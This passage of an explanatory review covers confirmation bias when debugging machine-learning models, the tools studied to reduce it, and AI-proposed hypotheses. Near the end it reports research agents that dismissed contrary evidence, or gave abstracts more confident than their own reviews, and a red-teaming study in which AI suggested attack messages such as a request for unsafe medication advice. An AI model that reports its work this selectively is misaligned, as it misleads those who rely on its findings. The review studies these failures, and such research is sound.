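One ASQ-IT user tested a hypothesis well by varying one condition at a time. This participant suspected that the agent lost control when it was either in "lane 2 and above another car" or just "above another car". They asked for clips that met both conditions and saw the agent lose control. They then asked for clips with the car above another one in any lane, and restricted the lanes when most of the results still came from lane 2. They also considered whether lane 2 alone was enough but quickly ruled that out. They found that both conditions were necessary.

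Another user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Their account gives little detail, like the account of the colour theory in the bird-classifier study, but it suggests that people can use a good search tool to look only for what they expect.

ASQ-IT users watched an average of 30 clips while testing, compared with 47 in the other group, so the gain probably didn't come from seeing more evidence. The menus may have helped, since they listed both parts of the correct answer. A menu for debugging a bird classifier might not include "cactus", and even the ASQ-IT menus didn't cover speed, which several users had ideas about.

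ASQ-IT mainly addresses the choice of tests. An expert has to define the conditions in advance, and users have to learn how to combine them. In a separate test with 40 members of the public, most learned the basics after about ten minutes' training, but some struggled with conditions that had to change or stay the same during a clip. The tool also can't show anything that isn't in its library. If every test photo of a hooded merganser contains water, no query will find one without water.

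### Starting from confident mistakes

ESCAPE, a tool for debugging image classifiers, influences which failures people look at first. Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2023) wanted people to look at confident errors, photos that the model misclassified while giving its answer a high score. Such errors may indicate that the model has learned to rely on something irrelevant.

The tool takes the user through four stages. She finds the classes with many confident errors, compares the misclassified photos with others to see what sets them apart, checks a suspected feature against the training data, and decides whether to correct it. The tool shows the groups of photos side by side, so she might see cats that the model mistook for dogs next to dogs that it recognised correctly, and notice grass in both.

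Ahn and colleagues tested ESCAPE with 22 people who had experience of machine learning or statistics. The model classified photos of cats and dogs, and the researchers had arranged the training photos so that certain features were associated with one animal. Half the participants used ESCAPE, and the others used a confusion matrix and a list of photos with the true label, the model's prediction and its confidence.

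| Feature and the animal it went with | Found with ESCAPE (11 people) | Found with the matrix and list (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cages, with cats | 8 | 2 |
| Grass, with dogs | 7 | 1 |
| People, with dogs | 6 | 4 |
| Red or pink objects, with cats | 1 | 0 |
| Jeans or sky blue, with dogs | 0 | 1 |

On average, people found two of the five features with ESCAPE and 0.7 without it. Hardly anyone in either group found the two features with the weakest links to either animal. So the tool helped people find more of the obvious problems, but not the subtle ones.

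The advice to look at confident errors may not explain the difference. Four ESCAPE users said they preferred to look at these first, but the tool also had a map that placed similar photos together, the side-by-side view and other displays, while the comparison group had very little. Eight of the 11 people without ESCAPE contrasted cases unprompted, so the idea was not new to them, but they may have found it slow to do from a list.

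All sessions lasted about an hour, including 15 minutes of introduction, so a large difference in available time is unlikely. People rated ESCAPE as slightly harder to use than the simple display, but the difference could have been due to chance.

ESCAPE can also show people that a hypothesis is too narrow. In a separate trial, an expert noticed cages in some misclassified photos and suspected that the model linked cages with cats. He asked the tool for the photos that the model associated most strongly with cages. Some showed tiles, leashes and floor rugs, which suggested that the model was responding to stripes and grids in general. He could not have discovered this by looking only at more photos of cages. This is only one case, but it shows how a tool can bring up examples from outside a hypothesis without the user having to think of them.

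The tool also allows a better test of a correction. For the room classifier, practitioners usually said they would make a change and see whether accuracy rose. Ahn and colleagues weakened the link between grass and dogs in 200 training photos, and accuracy rose from 91.8 to 93.2 per cent. When they treated 200 random photos instead, accuracy was 91.5 per cent. The comparison makes it less likely that any change would have helped, although the gain is small.

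One of their suggestions could make confirmation bias worse. They noticed that participants relied on common sense, for instance by expecting cats to be indoors, and proposed using it to filter out features that seem far-fetched. That would save time, but it could also hide a model's strangest associations, which are often ones nobody would have guessed, such as recognising a woodpecker by a cactus.

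### Giving programmers a second explanation

People often stick with their first explanation because they can't think of another. Alaboudi and LaToza (2020), in *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, gave programmers alternative explanations to see whether this would help.

Twenty programmers in a graduate course each worked on three short web programs, each with one defect. For each program, they first saw only how it behaved, then saw the code, and finally could run and change it. At every stage they wrote down what they thought was wrong. They had no help with one program. For another, they received two possible locations of the defect, and for the remaining one, two possible explanations with instructions for testing them. In each pair, the first suggestion was always wrong and the second was always right.

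Without help, programmers came up with few hypotheses, typically two each per defect, and most were wrong. Before they saw the code, only 3 of their 27 hypotheses were correct. By the end of the sessions, 15 of 38 were correct.

| Help | Defects fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two places to look | 13 of 20 |
| Two explanations | 16 of 20 |

Alaboudi and LaToza report that people's odds of fixing the defect were six times as high when they had the explanations, after adjusting for the program and the person's experience. The unadjusted success rates were 80 per cent with the explanations and 55 per cent without help.

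The programmers took about the same time in all three conditions, so extra time probably doesn't explain the improvement. But one of the two suggested explanations was correct and came with advice on how to check it, so the improvement isn't surprising, even though the other explanation was wrong. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if both suggestions were wrong, or whether a merely plausible alternative would make someone reconsider a bad idea.

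Comparing two explanations could still help with biased reading. Someone who has written down both colour and shape as possible causes is more likely to notice when a saliency map fits both. The two places in the code may have helped programmers so little because they came with no explanations to compare. One programmer said they knew which lines to look at but were still not sure how to fix the code.

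In 6 of the 20 failed sessions, the programmer had written down the right cause but still didn't manage to fix the program.

### Looking for two rules instead of one

People were much more likely to solve Wason's number task at their first attempt when they were asked to find two rules instead of one. In a study reported in 1980, Tweney and colleagues told people to discover one rule for "Dax" sets of numbers and another for "Med" sets. Dax was Wason's original rule, numbers in increasing order, and Med was everything else. The researchers answered each set with "Dax" or "Med" instead of "yes" or "no". Twelve of 20 people got the rule right at their first attempt, compared with 6 of Wason's 29.

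Both versions give people the same information, since "Med" only means "not Dax", but the Med label gives them a second hypothesis to run positive tests on. Someone who thinks that Dax means "goes up by two" will also want to test her idea of Med, so she might try 1, 2, 3, expecting to hear "Med". She hears "Dax" instead and discovers that her rule is too narrow.

Telling people to try to disprove their ideas worked less well. In the same series of experiments, this instruction changed which numbers people chose but didn't help them find the rule.

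Psychologists have also prompted people to think in opposites. The opposite of 2, 4, 6 might be 6, 4, 2, which few people would otherwise try and which breaks the real rule. Like the two-rule version, this prompt takes almost no effort and helps people choose tests, but neither method gives them a reason to keep searching once they feel sure.

A debugger could copy the two-rule version by asking "When does the model succeed?" as well as "When does it fail?" This would work less well than it does with numbers, because failures are usually rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 photos, random photos of normally coloured birds would seldom contradict the idea that the model gets them right.

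If she has labels, she can do much better by asking for normally coloured birds that the model got wrong, which gives her 50 counterexamples straight away. She can't use them to estimate how often the model fails on normally coloured birds, but she can see from them that atypical colouring isn't the only problem.

### Asking for both sides, and making them visible

People can also be biased in how they treat evidence they already have. Myside bias is the tendency to produce or favour arguments for one's own side. In one study, telling people to look for evidence on both sides reduced it from 50 to 27.5 per cent.

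That is a large drop for one sentence of instruction, but it may not mean that anyone changed their opinion. A person can list two points against her view because she was asked to, then ignore both. The instruction also lets her spend longer on the other side, so the extra time could account for part of the effect. The equivalent for someone debugging a model would be "write down two photos that count against your idea." This would mainly help her interpret the photos she already has, and it can only work if some of them count against her idea.

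Visual displays are meant to do the same without requiring more effort from people. In a study published in 2008, Cook and Smallman gave 27 naval trainees and reservists sets of evidence with equal amounts for and against a hypothesis. The evidence was sometimes in a list and sometimes in a diagram that showed how far each item supported or contradicted the hypothesis. People picked too much supporting evidence in both cases, but their choices were more balanced with the diagram. They still tended to rank the most supportive items as the most important.

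Other displays of this kind have had less success, but at worst they made no difference. The main drawback is the work of building them, because someone must decide what each piece of evidence supports, and in debugging that is often what is in dispute. If a debugger sorts saliency maps into "for" and "against" herself, the diagram will show her bias without reducing it.

### Showing people where they haven't looked

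Some ideas have not been tested against confirmation bias. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes one, an image search tool for pathologists. A pathologist enters a picture of tissue, and the tool finds similar pictures from earlier patients, along with their diagnoses. She can then refine the search, for example by marking a region or moving a slider to find more images of tissue with fused glands.

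The pathologists used these refinements to check how likely a diagnosis was, and felt reassured if more and more of the results had the diagnosis they suspected. Cai and colleagues saw a danger in this, because the user is steering the search towards those results. One pathologist shared this worry and asked how much of the result reflected their own interpretation, "hoping to get that response back".

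The researchers suggest two remedies, neither of which they built or tested. The tool could highlight refinements the user hasn't tried, or alert her when a refinement turns up more evidence for a diagnosis she isn't considering. They found no sign that the existing tool made diagnoses worse, but their study had only 12 pathologists, and they say detecting small differences would take a full clinical trial.

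Users' comments give the first suggestion a little support. One said that seeing the list of sliders could remind them of a feature they hadn't thought to check. Another said the tools had made them think a lot, "maybe too much", so reminders could also lead people to waste time on unlikely possibilities.

In debugging, such a display might show which species, backgrounds and lighting conditions a person has opened so far. It would address narrow search and early stopping, but it can only show gaps in the categories that somebody has put into it. If nobody had listed backgrounds, someone could check every species and every kind of lighting and still miss the cactus. Retrieving counter-evidence, as Johnson and colleagues propose, can challenge the current hypothesis but won't lead anyone to a new area.

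### One session with the bird classifier

The best-supported of these steps can be used together in a single session, such as one in which the debugger with 1,000 test photos and 100 errors has noticed a few oddly coloured birds among the errors.

She starts with the confusion matrix and works through it one species at a time. For each species, she looks at a few randomly chosen errors and notes what the model did, why it might have done so and what she would change. She also compares these errors with correct predictions for the same species. In the woodpecker row, she sees that the birds the model got right are beside cactuses and the ones it got wrong aren't.

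She now writes down two explanations that make different predictions: "the model fails on atypical colouring" and "the model fails when the usual background is missing". Before opening any more photos, she writes down which ones the model should get wrong under each explanation.

To test them, she needs photos chosen by colour and background, regardless of whether the model was right. Suppose 50 photos lack the usual background, none of which show oddly coloured birds (the figures are again invented). She takes ten photos at random from each group:

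| Group | Photos | Errors in the whole group | Errors to expect in ten photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical colouring, usual background | 80 | 50 | About 6 |
| Usual colouring, background missing | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Usual colouring, usual background | 870 | 20 | 0 |

With 30 photos, she finds out that both explanations are partly right and that neither is enough alone.

Sorting the photos takes the most time. If she goes through them in random order at five seconds each, she will need about 200 photos, or 17 minutes, to find ten with the background missing. She should hide the model's answers while sorting so they can't influence which group she puts a photo in.

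She next lists and opens the 20 errors that fit neither explanation, because they are the most likely to show her something new. Before she stops, she checks which species and conditions she hasn't looked at, and uses an estimate from a random sample to judge whether more searching is worthwhile.

None of these steps has been through a controlled test in exactly this form:

| Step | Closest evidence | What is extrapolated |
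|---|---|---|
| Finish one species before the next, answering the same questions | The After-Action Review study | From a game-playing agent to photos, and from the whole procedure to parts of it |
| Compare errors with correct predictions | The ESCAPE study | That the comparison helped, and not the tool's other displays |
| Write down two rival explanations | The study of programmers, and the two-rule number task | That explanations she thinks of herself help as much as ones she is given |
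| Write down predictions first | None that isolates it | The whole benefit |
| Choose photos by condition, whatever the model's answer | The ASQ-IT study | From clips of driving to photos, on the basis of 13 people |
| List what she hasn't looked at | Only a proposal | The whole benefit |

If she doesn't have time for every step, choosing photos by condition matters most. The case for it is based on more than a small experiment, because a sample chosen this way can contradict her hypothesis whatever her state of mind. Writing down a rival explanation comes next, since it takes a minute and helps her decide which conditions to compare. The species-by-species review takes longest, and a debugger who already knows the model is unfit for use may reasonably leave it until after the first repair.

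## Does it help when an AI system proposes the hypotheses?

A debugger can now give a language model thousands of outputs and ask what is wrong with the system that produced them. The answer may include a cause she would never have considered, but it may also become her first idea, which she then defends. In one study, people who had AI suggestions while testing a shopping chatbot found more failures and tried a broader range of attacks. In another, hypotheses from methods that experts had rated highly made no difference, on average, to how well people did a task. Neither result shows whether people gave up a wrong idea any sooner.

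### Hypotheses about a board game

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They wanted to know how the model's behaviour changed during training, including any faults it picked up. They had 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, far too many to read.

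In one of the two methods used to generate hypotheses, a language model summarised each game and then summarised those summaries for each round of training. A second language model read the results and proposed 14 hypotheses, for example that the player took bigger risks in its opening moves as training went on.

The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers ran the game records through a different language model from the one that played, and looked for features that became more or less active in later games. Another language model described each feature and grouped similar ones. One group covered references to Napoleon, royal titles and empires, which led to the hypothesis that the player increasingly talked like an emperor.

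These leads were sometimes useful. One feature picked up duplicate messages, which weren't surprising because the player earned a small reward for each message it sent. When the researchers followed up on this lead by hand, they noticed that the player had also started writing duplicate diary entries, for which it earned nothing.

### What experts liked and what helped

Three developers of the Diplomacy software rated 54 hypotheses without knowing how the researchers had generated each one. They judged whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was helpful, meaning that they would want to explore it further and could.

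| Source | Hypotheses rated | Helpful | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 14 | 90% | 86% |
| Groups of features | 20 | 85% | 83% |
| Single features | 20 | 63% | 72% |

Yan and colleagues then tested whether hypotheses helped people judge which of two short passages from the games came from later in training. Each of the 32 participants answered five questions without help, then answered the same five again with a hypothesis to consider.

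Without a hypothesis, people were right about 48 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With one, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the hypothesis. The averages below count each hypothesis equally:

| Source | Hypotheses tested | Raised accuracy | Lowered accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 6 | 1 | 5 | 32% |
| Features | 12 | 7 | 5 | 57% |
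| All | 18 | 8 | 10 | 48% |

On average, the hypotheses made no difference. People given hypotheses from summaries, the source that the experts had rated highest, did worse than chance.

A hypothesis can be true of the games as a whole and still mislead someone who uses it to compare two passages. Suppose the player becomes more aggressive during training, but a passage from early in training contains a threat and the later one doesn't. Anyone who trusts the hypothesis will pick the wrong passage. The researchers suggest that short passages were a particular problem for the hypotheses from summaries, which mostly concern strategy over a whole game. One was that the player became less likely to be knocked out early, which a passage of about 250 tokens would rarely show.

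The gap between how useful the hypotheses seemed and how useful they were may therefore be smaller than it looks. The experts knew the software and were judging what to investigate next. A developer with the complete games might have got more out of the same hypotheses. But the experts' ratings clearly couldn't predict whether a hypothesis would help someone else interpret new examples.

The figures for individual hypotheses are also unreliable. There were 277 answers, and if about half came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis had only about eight answers. The published figures appear to compare every hypothesis with the same 48 per cent, so a hypothesis that happened to come with difficult passages would look harmful even if it had no effect. Everyone had already answered each question alone, so some may have stuck to their first answers and others may have benefited from seeing the question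 again.

The researchers also gave the same kind of question to three language models. Hypotheses from groups of features significantly improved the models' answers in 26 of 29 cases, and those from summaries in 3 of 14. This automatic check correctly identified the summaries as the weaker source, but it greatly overestimated how often the features would help people.

### Suggestions for testing a shopping chatbot

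One practitioner told *WeAudit*'s designers that people who came across a harmful output often formed a hypothesis about a broader bias and wanted to try a similar input. The designers wanted to help testers without steering them in a narrow direction.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) adapted WeAudit's procedure and added AI assistance at several points. Each of the 71 participants tested a shopping chatbot with and without this help. With it, the tester specified a kind of shopper, a product and the types of failure to look for, and a language model suggested three messages to send. To look for unsafe advice, for example, it might suggest a message from someone whose mother can't afford her medication, asking which supplements could replace it. The tester could send a suggested message, edit it or write a new one. After the conversation, a second tool listed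 possible failures and a third drafted a report.

The average success rate of people's attacks rose from 4.0 per cent to 14.2 per cent with AI assistance, and individual testers tried a broader range of attacks. Weaver's map of concepts also widened people's search but did not lead them to more failures.

The suggestions introduced testers to strategies they hadn't thought of, but they could also narrow what people tried next. This narrowing is unsurprising, because the suggestions depend on the types of failure the tester chose at the start and, once a conversation is under way, build on the chatbot's latest reply. A tester who suspects only privacy problems may get several clever ways to test for them and none to test for dangerous advice, so the assistant can widen her search within her first idea without giving her any reason to doubt it.

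Testers also often accepted the list of failures and the draft report with few changes. That may have been reasonable if the list was accurate, but a tester who accepts the list without rereading the conversation will miss any failures the tool missed.

People received all three kinds of help together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the suggestions. The range of attacks is also hard to compare fairly, because the researchers labelled messages using the same 12 attack strategies that the tool drew its suggestions from. The tool would therefore tend to do well on any count of strategies. The chatbot and the tool that suggested messages both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

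### Do language models test their own ideas?

An AI assistant that proposes a hypothesis may also choose the examples that test it. If it mostly chooses examples that fit the hypothesis, the debugger starts with a biased sample, even if she is open-minded.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested language models on a version of Wason's number task, with no human participants. In each of up to 45 rounds, a model guessed the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule. The rules varied, and the starting numbers always fitted several of them.

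The researchers tested 11 AI set-ups, six of which wrote out their reasoning before answering. All 11 chose more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that did not. The share of tests that did not fit ranged from about one in eight to about four in ten.

They then tried two prompts based on methods that psychologists had used with people. One told the model to take a property of its last three numbers and try the opposite. The other asked it to find two complementary rules, "Dax" and "Med". Averages of the published results differ between the two types of model:

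| Models | Prompt | Found the rule | Tests that broke the guess, per test that fitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | None | 42% | 0.30 |
| | Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| | Two rules | 57% | 0.65 |
| Five without | None | 19% | 0.44 |
| | Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| | Two rules | 13% | 0.46 |

Prompts to think in opposites or look for two rules helped the models that reasoned before answering. Among the other models, thinking in opposites helped slightly, but looking for two rules did more harm than good. Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, which matches the figures for the reasoning models alone.

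A preference for confirming tests can't be the main reason why some models do worse than others. The reasoning models found the rule more than twice as often as the others, even though fewer of their tests were examples that didn't fit their own guesses. Tests that fit a guess can also be useful, because they can reveal that the guess is too broad.

The researchers also trained models to imitate the tests that models had chosen when prompted to think in opposites. The trained models found more rules without the prompt. They also did better at a new puzzle, working out which objects switched on a machine, though not as well as models that received the prompt for that puzzle. On a set of competition maths problems, a small trained model solved 60 per cent within six attempts, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained version. A larger model improved less, and its gain could have been due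 to chance.

The researchers list debugging among the tasks on which they haven't tried this. Someone debugging a model could still ask her assistant, in one sentence, for examples that would contradict its hypothesis, but nobody has measured whether doing so would improve her own conclusions. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose their tests differently.

### A doubt raised and then dismissed

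Asking an AI assistant for objections may not be enough if it then ignores them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examined 800 attempts by AI agents to carry out research projects alone, including the agents' code, data and final reports.

One agent generated artificial data about slipping and tested whether any model could classify it with more than 85 per cent accuracy. None could, so the agent reported that its hypothesis was refuted. In its discussion, it called it "plausible" that its data was harder than real data, but then dismissed the possibility with three arguments that didn't address it. An earlier version of the data, with larger slips, had led to 100 per cent accuracy, which was evidence that the difficulty depended on the agent's own settings.

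Fei and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The agent's record is much clearer than the record of the participant with the colour theory, because it contains both the contrary evidence and the agent's reasons for rejecting it. The cause is less clear. A language model may just write a defence of whatever conclusion is already in its draft, which need not be the same process as a person's attachment to an idea.

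According to an AI judge, agents acknowledged contrary evidence and then left it out of their conclusions in 61 per cent of the 800 attempts. The judge mostly agreed with human experts on a sample of 50, but the researchers don't report the level of agreement on this specific problem, so the figure is a rough estimate.

Nobody measured how people responded to these reports, but they could mislead a reader. Another agent reported in its abstract that its simple forecasting model had 22.4 per cent less error than a neural network. Later in the same document, in its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the network had barely learned anything. Someone who read only the abstract would have had a confident hypothesis and no reason to question it, because they would have missed the best objection.

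### Should she look first or ask first?

If a debugger asks an AI assistant for a hypothesis before she opens any photos, its answer may determine which ones she opens, but if she looks first, she may already have her own idea to defend when she asks. No published study seems to have varied the order or number of AI-generated hypotheses while people debugged a model.

A related study suggests that people's attitudes to AI may matter more than the first few suggestions they see. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels that an AI system had added to tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the labels on the first three tables had no effect on how participants handled the next seven, but those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Participants checked single labels and didn't have to explain why the AI was wrong, so the order of suggestions could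 matter more in debugging.

It would also be easy to mistake a change in readiness to agree for a change in skill. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a study of people judging whether a theme is present in a text, separates the two with measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real cases that a person recognises, F is the share of other cases in which she wrongly says yes, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means she is better at telling real cases from the others, and a lower c means she says yes more readily.

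Suppose a debugger checks saliency maps for signs that a model relies on colour (the figures are invented). Working alone, she recognises 69 per cent of the real cases and wrongly sees the problem in 31 per cent of the others, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a criterion (c) of 0. After her assistant suggests colour as the cause, she recognises 84 per cent of the real cases but also sees the problem in 50 per cent of the others. Her d′ is still 1, but her c has fallen to −0.5. She finds more real problems only because she says yes more easily, so the assistant would look helpful in a study that counted only the real problems she found.
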